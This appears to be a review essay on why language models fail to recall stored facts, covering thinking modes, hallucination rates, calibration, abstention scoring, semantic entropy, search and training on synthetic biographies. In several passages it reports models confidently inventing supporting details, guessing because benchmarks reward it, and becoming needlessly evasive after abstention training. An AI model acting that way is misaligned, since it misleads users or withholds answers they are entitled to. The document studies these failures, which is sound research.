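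Thinking helps even with short factual questions. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, three models whose thinking can be switched on and off. The weights are the same in both settings, so the stored facts are too. They used the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled up to 100 answers per question in each setting and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, pass@k nearly doubled.

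A gap at high k is informative because thinking could raise accuracy in two ways. It could make a fairly common right answer more common, or it could bring out one that almost never appears. This table gives a made-up example of each:

| Question and setting | One sample | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common answer, no thinking | 20% | 89% | 100% |
| Common answer, thinking | 40% | 99% | 100% |
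| Rare answer, no thinking | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Rare answer, thinking | 2% | 18% | 87% |

With enough samples, the gap disappears for the common answer, but for the rare answer it grows from tiny with one sample to huge with 100. So if a gap persists at k = 100, thinking must be bringing out some answers the model would otherwise hardly ever give.

Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, though. If thinking leads a model to spread its guesses over more names or years, pass@100 rises even if the model recalls nothing new. The Qwen result is also weaker because Gekhman and colleagues used the developer's recommended settings, which apply nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 when thinking is on and 0.8 when it is off. The lower threshold may keep some right answers from ever appearing. Gemini 2.5 Flash had identical settings in both modes, so its result is better evidence. The difference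 in Qwen's settings also weakens the paper's finding that less capable models gain more from thinking, because Qwen was the least capable of the three.

The few questions that need several steps can't explain the overall gain from thinking. About 90% of SimpleQA Verified questions need only one fact, and Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that thinking helped more with the questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps, though there were too few of these to rule out a difference.

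### Filler text in place of reasoning

Some of the benefit comes from the extra computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning, and had the model answer from there. Accuracy was higher than without reasoning, at 26.2% versus 20.6% on SimpleQA Verified and 55.4% versus 45.7% on EntityQuestions.

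Meaningless text can help because the model can use the internal states of earlier tokens when it processes later ones. Extra tokens therefore give it more computation for gathering information about the subject before it answers. The paper calls this the computational buffer effect.

The model might also do better in thinking mode for other reasons, such as having seen more training examples in that mode. To check this, the researchers also tested a single "Let me think." The long filler consistently did better than the single sentence, so length itself matters. But the rise from 20.6% to 26.2% includes any effect of the mode, and only the gap between the long and short filler is evidence that extra computation helps.

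On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of adding filler grew until the input was about 2,000 tokens long, then fell at about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. Thousands of repetitions of one sentence are unlike a model's normal input, so this decline may not apply to long passages of real reasoning.

Filler never fully matched real reasoning, but it came close on single-answer accuracy. Most of the gain in single-answer accuracy therefore didn't depend on what the reasoning contained. In another analysis, which left out 2–4% of the questions, accuracy with real reasoning was 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions.

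### Recalling related facts first

The content of the reasoning also helps. On these questions, the model mostly lists candidate answers, recalls related facts, or plans web searches it can't carry out, and it rarely derives the answer logically. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the related facts make the answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call factual priming.

In one example, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" With thinking switched off, it wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from this reasoning, removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. It again answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with filler of the same length, it named the seventh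 king.

They repeated this test on both sets of questions:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the facts stated in each piece of reasoning.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed facts that only repeated the question.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed any statement that gave away the right answer, or the answer the model had gone on to give.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the question again, using either the remaining facts or filler of similar length.

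The facts worked much better than the filler. They recovered most of the gain in pass@k even with thinking off. When the researchers replaced the original reasoning with the facts and left thinking mode on, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as with full reasoning, using far less text.

The third step left in mentions of the right answer that didn't link it to the question. A list that names Marta Lind in passing might help a model guess that she designed the lighthouse, so the researchers also tried removing every fact that mentioned the answer. The benefit shrank but was still considerably larger than with filler.

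The Nepal question is unusually well suited to reasoning, because counting through a list of kings is close to reasoning in steps. WikiProfile is a better comparison for most questions. There, models could often complete a passage correctly but not answer a plain question about the same fact. When a model recalls related facts before it answers, it may be rebuilding part of the context in which it learned the answer.

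### False facts in the reasoning

The model recalls these related facts from memory, so some are false. Gekhman and colleagues used a second model with web search to check every fact extracted from up to 100 pieces of reasoning per question. They left out reasoning that stated no facts or contained facts the search model couldn't verify. The table shows how often the rest led to a right answer.

| Facts in the reasoning | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
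|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Question difficulty probably explains much of this gap, since a model that knows little about a subject tends to get both the related facts and the answer wrong.

To allow for this, the researchers compared reasoning with and without false facts on the same question, using questions with at least ten examples of each. They plotted the share of right answers with false facts against the share without them, and fitted a line. A slope of 1 through the origin would mean that false facts made no difference. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. If the line passes through the origin, a model that gets a question right 50% of the time when its reasoning has no false facts would get it right about 42% of the time when its reasoning contains one.

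Even that may be too large, because measurement noise can flatten a fitted line. Suppose the model's true success rates average 50% and vary between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points. With only ten clean examples per question, an ordinary regression would give a slope of about 0.85 even if false facts did no harm. Most questions probably had more examples, which would reduce the problem, and averaging the difference between the two rates would avoid it.

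In the paper's final experiment, the researchers made another estimate by simulating a system that keeps only certain pieces of reasoning for each question and calculating how often its answers would be right.

| Reasoning kept | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only if it states facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only if it states facts and all are correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

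Every row covers the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the differences. Requiring the facts to be correct added only 1.1 points on SimpleQA Verified and 1.4 on EntityQuestions. The gap between reasoning with and without false facts must be larger than these gains, because the middle row includes both kinds. But it is probably much smaller than the 15 and 39 points in the first comparison. A false fact in the reasoning is a good warning that the answer may be wrong, but weaker evidence that it caused the error.

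The review *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) recommends a more direct test, which is to insert supported, unsupported and refuted statements into a model's reasoning and measure how often the model reuses them.

The selection method isn't practical yet. It needs a web search for every fact in the reasoning, and a system that can search the web might as well look up the answer.

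### Right answers that thinking overturns

Thinking can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models on TriviaQA with thinking on and off. In the 8-billion-parameter model, thinking corrected wrong answers on 11.7% of all questions and made right answers wrong on 7.5%, a net gain of 4.2 points. Across five model sizes, the net gain ranged from 3.7 to 6.9 points and was largest in the smallest model.

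In one example, a model correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island, but when it reasoned first, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Wang and colleagues found that the reasoning in such cases often contained phrases like "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure".

Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the models sampled their answers in both modes. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time in either mode, it will go from right to wrong in 24% of comparisons and from wrong to right in another 24%. Running each mode twice would show how many answers change by chance. The net gain doesn't have this problem, since chance changes in the two directions cancel out on average.

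### More right answers or fewer wrong ones

A model that is allowed to decline to answer can improve by giving more right answers or fewer wrong ones, and thinking doesn't always do both. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested six models with little or no thinking and then with a modest amount. The table shows the results on 800 SimpleQA questions, as percentages before and after the increase in thinking.

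| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 |

When they reasoned before answering, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 also gave more right answers, but their wrong answers increased by more. The Qwen3 models gave no more right answers but many fewer wrong ones, because they declined to answer more often.

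Thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of right answers by 9.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 19.0. If a right answer earns one point, thinking therefore raises the model's score only when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.5 points. Thinking raises GPT-5's score whatever the penalty.

The comparison for Claude is less reliable, because its thinking-mode prompt also included an instruction to use all its thinking tokens. Most of the other models had instructions to answer only when sure, but GPT-5 mini and Claude did not, because they declined to answer more than 80% of the questions when given that instruction.

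### When more thinking stops helping

Turning on thinking often helps, but extending it usually adds little. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models on three sets of questions with increasing amounts of thinking. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at its highest setting, with almost no change in accuracy. On SimpleQA, GPT-5's F1 score stayed around 52% while its reasoning grew tenfold. The two Gemini 2.5 models were exceptions, probably because the lowest thinking limit cut their reasoning short.

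Several models also gave more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined at the lowest setting. Grok-3 mini's share of wrong answers fell by 4.4 points, but 93% of the errors it avoided became refusals rather than right answers.

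gpt-oss-20b's reasoning suggests one way this happens. Asked about an award, the model first wrote that the year was "maybe" 2005, then invented supporting details and ended up "fairly sure" of a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They also report that the wrong answer first appeared 17% of the way through the reasoning at the highest setting, compared with 46% at the lowest. This is weak evidence that the model settled on an answer sooner, because longer reasoning lowers the percentage even if the answer appears at the same point. For example, a name that appears after 200 tokens is halfway through 400 tokens of reasoning but only a tenth of the way through 2,000.

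There is also a mathematical limit on what thinking can achieve. Let A be the right answer, M the trained model and R its final reply. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For any question, Zhao and colleagues show that:

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

The reply depends on the right answer only through the trained model, because everything the model writes while thinking comes from its own weights and the question. More thinking therefore can't add information about a fact that training never supplied. If there are m equally likely answers, it follows that:

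P(wrong) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m

For a birthday that the model never saw, m is 365 and I(A; M) is zero, so the model will be wrong at least 88% of the time. This bound is loose, since a random guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time. Declining to answer also counts as wrong here. If the fact is in the weights, I(A; M) can be large, and the formula doesn't rule out finding the fact by thinking. So thinking can help the model recall a fact it has stored, but it can't supply a missing one unless the model can work it out from other stored facts.

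An experiment with a search tool fits this account. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 hard research questions, with and without search. With search, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged, and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

### Comparisons between different models

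The idea that reasoning makes models less truthful comes mostly from comparing different models. The best-known figures are from OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3 and o4-mini, a report on the models' safety tests. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 had an accuracy of 59% and a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for the older o1. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more accurate claims and more false ones. The smaller o4-mini did worse on both measures, with an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48%.

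But o1 also reasons before answering, so these figures can't show whether reasoning causes errors. They are better evidence that a newer model can know or recall more while also answering too readily.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) suggests the opposite. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, while gpt-5-main, a faster model without the same training to think, got 46% right and 47% wrong. These are also different models, so the gap may not come only from thinking. Two smaller models, which both think, show how much training can change the number of wrong answers. The thinking version of GPT-5 mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong.

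Comparisons of open models also don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the data, rewards and training methods change together, as *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* points out. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that four models became more accurate on SimpleQA and TriviaQA after training on worked examples followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Most models trained with reinforcement learning alone became less accurate, and training on examples alone also made models less factual. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports large increases in errors after similar training, but on tests such as TruthfulQA and HaluEval, which mostly measure something other than recall of obscure facts.

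*PhantomBench* (2026), which studies how models respond when they lack knowledge, found that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models. But gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one, so longer reasoning alone can't explain the difference. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's system card for that model, writes that higher effort can help but often turns "I don't know" into a wrong answer. He gives no figures for this, but the pattern matches what Zhao and colleagues measured in several other models.

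### Errors that are harder to detect

Reasoning before answering may also make the remaining errors harder to detect. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested eight ways of detecting wrong answers, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. On a multiple-choice science test, the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7%. But token probability became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, with its AUC falling from 0.86 to 0.77.

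In the main experiment, detection got worse in 440 of 768 combinations (57%) of model, prompt, dataset and method, and improved or stayed the same in the rest. Some of the decline may occur because reasoning corrects the errors that are easiest to detect and leaves the harder ones. A fairer test would compare only questions that the model gets wrong both with and without reasoning.

One such question asked for Walter Matthau's first film. With step-by-step reasoning, a model's output cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated confidence in a wrong answer rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still showed that the answer was uncertain, because a few samples named the right film, *The Kentuckian*. Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods based on agreement between samples are more robust than others. Their results on TriviaQA don't support this, since the two methods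 of this kind got worse in 36 of 48 combinations. They tested only open models, most of them small.

### When the extra cost is worth it

In Zhao and colleagues' SimpleQA test, even modest thinking used about 190 to 620 tokens per question, though the answers usually need fewer than ten. The extra tokens are most likely to be worthwhile when a large model knows the general subject but gives unstable or wrong answers to plain questions. Thinking often repaired this kind of recall failure on WikiProfile. It will help a small model much less with questions about obscure subjects, as the Qwen3 results show, unless the aim is to make the model decline more often.

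Anyone choosing a setting should test the same model on a few hundred questions with thinking off, low and high, and count right, wrong and declined answers separately. If the high setting gives about as many right answers as the low one, the extra tokens are wasted and may be turning declined answers into wrong ones. When search is available, those tokens are usually better used to find and read sources.

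## Deciding whether to answer, decline or look it up

When longer reasoning turns a refusal into a wrong answer, the user is no longer warned that the model may not know. Models can fail to express doubt, just as they can fail to express a fact they have stored. For example, a model asked ten times who designed a building may name six different architects and still sound certain each time.

### Why guessing pays

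Kalai and colleagues trace much of this overconfidence to the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average, while declining earns none, so guessing is better even when q is tiny. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined work this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for declining. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that makes a model decline when unsure can appear to make the model worse.

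Their proposal is to state the scoring rule in the question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then:

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score of a guess is positive only if q is above t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). A guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. At 90% the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer.

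Wei and colleagues had already described a penalty for wrong answers, but they didn't include it in the prompts. When the penalty is unstated, a model that guesses more often scores better if the penalty is low, and one that declines more often scores better if it is high. When the prompt states the penalty, a single model can adjust how often it answers and score well at every penalty level.

### Tests of the proposal

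In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on SimpleQA with four commercial models. They also tested a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and declines if they don't. The table shows percentages of all questions. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and the percentage wrong is calculated from rounded scores.

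| Model | Right / wrong | Right / wrong with check | Net score | Net score, penalty of 1 stated | Net score, penalty stated and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 | 61 / 9 | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 | 42 / 14 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 | 36 / 15 | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 | 34 / 20 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the penalty raised the net score of all four models. The consistency check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers in three models and a third in Claude. It also removed some right answers, so it would lower scores on a leaderboard based on accuracy, even though it improves them under the stated penalty.

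The models didn't adjust enough, though. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also reports that, without the check, all four models had negative scores at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, even though the model had been told that answering raises the expected score only above that level.

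A model that follows a stated confidence threshold in a test may still guess in ordinary use, because users rarely state one, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment shows only that the proposed scores would favour a cautious method, and developers may keep competing on the old ones.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the penalty itself. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) used a penalty of 9 on engineering problems, some of them flawed. Models rejected more of the flawed problems, but some also rejected more of the valid ones. The paper notes that such a prompt makes declining more salient as well as more advantageous. A prompt that allows "I don't know" without mentioning a penalty would help separate the two effects.

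The most serious limit is that a model can follow the rule only if it has a usable estimate of q.

### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get such an estimate is to ask the model for it. Wei and colleagues asked OpenAI models for a best guess on each SimpleQA question and a percentage confidence in it. They then grouped the answers by stated confidence and checked what share of each group was right. A model is well calibrated if these shares match its stated confidence, so that about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. Answers with higher stated confidence were right more often, but all the models were consistently overconfident. The larger models were better calibrated than the smaller ones.

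A model can express its confidence in words instead of percentages. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model its earlier answer and prompts it to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each of which stands for a range of ten percentage points.

Newer models still often overstate their confidence. Hu and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones, but often still high. For one DeepSeek set-up, the average was nearly the same for both. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), confidence scores on TriviaQA and SimpleQA were close to zero when the model declined to answer but high when it answered wrongly, so low confidence mostly identified questions that the model was already declining.

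### Agreement between repeated answers

Wei and colleagues also asked the models each question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and measured how often the most common answer appeared. In every model, answers that appeared more often were more often right. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, an answer's frequency was roughly equal to its chance of being right.

They grouped answers by matching text, so "Saint Petersburg" and "St Petersburg" may have counted as different answers. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by grouping answers by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The researcher samples several answers and has a language model put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. With P(C_k | q) for the total probability of group k given the question q, the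 formula is:

semantic entropy = −Σ_k P(C_k | q) · log P(C_k | q)

If the token probabilities aren't available, the share of samples in each group can be used to estimate P(C_k | q). Suppose ten answers to the lighthouse question are "Marta Lind" four times, "M. Lind" twice, "Lind" once and "Erik Dahl" three times. Grouped by meaning, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy is 0.61 using natural logarithms. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 1.28 and overstate the uncertainty. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning.

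High semantic entropy is a good sign that a model lacks the knowledge to answer and is producing arbitrary answers that contradict each other, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls confabulation. But a model that gives the same false answer ten times has an entropy of 0, so the method misses the confident errors described earlier.

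### The cost of declining when unsure

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to withhold.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that answers 75% of questions correctly and has a confidence score with an AUC of 0.71. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers, or about 39 for every 100 questions. With an AUC of 0.85, it still has to withhold about 28% of its right answers, and this share falls below 5% only when the AUC reaches about 0.95. Published AUCs for realistic factual questions are mostly between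 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task.

These losses of right answers come from a simulation, and two scores with the same AUC can lead to different losses at a given error rate. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting how many right answers remain at each error rate. The plot also shows whether a new method distinguishes right from wrong answers better or merely declines more often.

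They conjecture that models may never separate truth from error well enough to avoid the loss, and argue that most progress on factual questions has come from models knowing more. GPT-6 Astra, which came out after their paper, may be a counterexample, because it was better at declining than GPT-5.6 Sol and no less accurate. The probes in earlier sections also suggest that a model's internal states contain some information that isn't reflected in its answers. There is probably room for improvement, though no published method comes close to an AUC of 0.95 on obscure facts.

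### How post-training affects calibration

Post-training, which covers instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, can make a model more overconfident. Pretraining rewards probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs, but a right-or-wrong reward favours giving all the probability to the most likely answer. Suppose that, given the model's information, there is a 60% chance that Marta Lind designed the lighthouse and a 40% chance that Erik Dahl did. A model that samples its answers in those proportions will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always answers "Lind" will be right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes the probability of "Lind" towards 1, although the answer still has only a 60% chance of being right.

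This would explain why GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy less closely after reinforcement learning. Yona and colleagues cite several other studies in which tuned models were more overconfident than their base versions. But o1-preview, which OpenAI trained to reason with reinforcement learning, was the best calibrated model in Wei and colleagues' tests. Yona and colleagues also cite two studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models. Perhaps the reasoning varies from sample to sample when a model is unsure, so that the final answers vary too.

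### Wording that matches the doubt

A model that is 60% sure can hedge instead of giving a flat answer or refusing, for example by saying, "I think it was Marta Lind, but I'm not sure." Yona and colleagues call such wording faithful if it matches the model's intrinsic uncertainty, meaning how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer when asked again. Current models mostly don't match their wording to their uncertainty. In earlier work from 2024, Yona and colleagues found that models typically sounded decisive even when their repeated answers conflicted.

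The 2026 paper proposes counting only confident errors as hallucinations. If a model declines to give 100 answers that each have a 60% chance of being right, it avoids about 40 errors but also withholds about 60 right answers. If it instead gives all 100 and marks each as uncertain, the user still gets the right answers. Yona and colleagues think avoiding confident errors is more achievable than eliminating all errors, because the model only has to report its own uncertainty and doesn't have to determine whether each answer is true. They call the ability to detect this uncertainty and act on it metacognition.

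The new definition does not make answers more accurate, and hedging helps only if users check the hedged answers. Neither helps when a model is confident but wrong, because a faithful model would then sound certain. A model might also learn to hedge whenever a question mentions a rare name, without using any signal of its own uncertainty. One way to test for this would be to vary the model's uncertainty while keeping the question the same.

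Current scoring gives developers little reason to make a model's wording match its confidence. On SimpleQA, hedging doesn't change the grade of a right answer or a wrong one.

### A less precise answer

A model can also give a vaguer answer that is more likely to be true. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering a question about a date with "Sometime in autumn" instead of inventing "September 30".

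Suppose a model gives a 25% probability that the Kelmar lighthouse opened in 1911, 35% for 1912, 25% for 1913, and 15% for all other years together. If these probabilities are well calibrated, "1912" has a 35% chance of being right, while "between 1911 and 1913" has an 85% chance. If the model is meant to answer only when it is at least 75% confident, it should decline to name a year but can give the range.

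Giving a less specific answer works best for dates, places and quantities, which have natural ranges. It is less useful for names, since "a Scandinavian architect" may not help someone who wants to know which one. SimpleQA would also grade a range as not attempted, so the model would get no credit for it.

### Training a model to decline

In the simplest form of abstention training, the developer tests which questions a model answers correctly, then trains it to answer those and to say "I don't know" to the rest. Yona and colleagues point out that the labels are fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training. If the model has stored the answer to a question labelled "I don't know", the training teaches it to withhold that answer.

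Models sometimes recall a fact only after thinking. If the developer labels which questions a model can answer by testing it with thinking off, the model learns to decline many that it could have answered. According to Yona and colleagues, training a model to refuse questions about obscure facts can make it evasive about well-known ones. Such training can also make the model less helpful with tasks such as coding.

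Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels by rewarding right answers, penalising wrong ones and giving nothing for declining. Most such methods use a single penalty, so the model learns a single level of caution. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) used the t/(1 − t) penalty to train models to follow whatever confidence target, t, the prompt gives.

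An earlier attempt failed because the model behaved the same way at every target. He and colleagues blame a step in the training algorithm, which compares several replies to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. Suppose half the replies are wrong and half decline to answer. A wrong reply scores −1 at a target of 0.5 and −9 at a target of 0.9. After the division, wrong replies get −1 and replies that decline get +1 at either target, so the size of the penalty has no effect. They therefore removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets during training, because very large penalties made training unstable.

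Across eight tests, mostly in mathematics and science, raising the target accuracy from 10% to 90% made the trained 4-billion-parameter model decline 49% of questions instead of 19%. The accuracy of its attempted answers rose from 68% to 81%, still below the 90% requested.

The method carried over poorly to obscure facts. The table compares a 30-billion-parameter model after ordinary reinforcement learning with the same model after training with targets. The shortfall is how far accuracy on attempted questions fell below the target, in percentage points, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. The score rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones according to the target, and a model that always declines gets 0.

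| Test | Accuracy when made to answer | Average shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (also used in training) | 68.9% → 66.6% | 3.8 → 0.9 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| AA-Omniscience | 18.2% → 20.0% | 26.5 → 20.9 | −0.20 → −0.02 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 9.4% → 8.3% | 37.2 → 36.8 | −0.31 → −0.13 |

On SimpleQA Verified, a shortfall of 36.8 points means that only about 9% of the attempted answers were right on average, barely more than when the model had to answer every question. The score improved because the model declined more often, but it was little better at choosing which questions to decline. He et al. suggest that errors on such tests more often come from missing facts, which leaves few questions the model can answer correctly. They may be right, but a model that lacks nearly all the facts should decline nearly all the questions, and this one still answered enough to score below zero.

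Better supervision may not be enough either. Yona and colleagues cite an experiment that trained models to confess their mistakes. The models learned to admit deliberate rule violations, but not to admit when they had stated false facts.

### What search repairs

Search can supply a missing fact. It can also help with recall failures, since the model can read the answer on a page instead of retrieving it from its weights. With search, models get nearly every SimpleQA Verified question right, but GPT-5 mini still answered only about half of Zhao and colleagues' harder research questions correctly.

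Some facts aren't online, such as the birthday of someone who never published it, and Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will therefore never reach 100%. If a test counts only right answers, a model whose search finds nothing can still expect a higher score from guessing than from declining to answer.

A model with a search tool also has to decide when to use it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and declining earns 0. Suppose also that searching leads to a right answer 95% of the time and a wrong one otherwise, and that each search takes time and money worth 0.05 points. Searching then earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 − 0.05 = 0.75 points on average, so answering from memory is better only if the model is at least 94% likely to be right. Without search, answering is better than declining if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

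A model deciding whether to look up an answer relies on the same estimate of confidence it uses to decide whether to decline. Yona and colleagues cite studies in which search agents wasted time looking up facts they already knew. Failing to search when the remembered answer is wrong is more dangerous. A model that is 98% confident in a false answer has no reason to search, so a rule that triggers a search only when the model is unsure will miss many of the errors that search could have fixed. Search results can also be wrong, so the model has to weigh them against what it remembers. Scores for final answers don't show how well a model makes these decisions, because a model that searches for everything can score highly even if it can't tell what it knows.

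### Choosing a response

The table matches each diagnosis to a response.

| Diagnosis | Typical signs | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable recall | Samples agree on the right answer | Answer | Answer |
| Missing fact | The model fails the completion task, and samples often disagree | Decline, or give a less precise answer | Search |
| Recall failure | The model passes the completion task but fails the plain question | Think, then answer if the samples agree | Think, then search if they still disagree |
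| Confidently wrong | Samples agree on a false answer | Remove misleading context and check the answer elsewhere | Search however confident the model is |

Someone running a live system can't make this diagnosis for each new question, because it requires knowing the right answer. They can diagnose a test set and use it to set a policy:

1. Collect a few hundred questions like those users ask, with known answers, and sample about ten replies to each.
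2. Choose the threshold t from the harm a wrong answer does. If it does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, t is 0.75.
3. On half the questions, find the highest semantic entropy at which at least a share t of the answers are right. Check this cut-off on the other half.
4. In use, answer when the entropy is below the cut-off. When it is above, let the model think and sample again, using a cut-off set in the same way with thinking on.
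5. If the answers still disagree too much, search, and decline if the search finds no reliable source.

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so a system that needs to use less might rely on the model's stated confidence instead, with a cut-off set on the same test questions. With either method, developers should read the wrong answers that fall on the confident side of the cut-off. If many of them concern one kind of fact, such as the dates of minor awards, the system should search for the answer to every question of that kind.

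## Training a model to recall more of what it stores

Search and abstention limit the damage from a recall failure. Training might prevent the failure, if developers knew why a model can store a fact and still not give it when asked. The clearest evidence on the cause comes from small models trained on invented facts, because the researchers control all the training text.

### Perfect memory of the text, wrong answers to questions

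Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A program turned these details into six-sentence biographies that always began with the birth date. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people. They tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in its training data.

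With one biography per person, the model memorised the text almost perfectly. Given a biography up to the point where a detail began, it predicted the next token more than 99% of the time. But it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, and more than half of those right answers were birth dates. A model five times larger also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the text. Varying the biographies made a large difference:

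| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One wording, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One wording, one random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, random orders | 96.6% |

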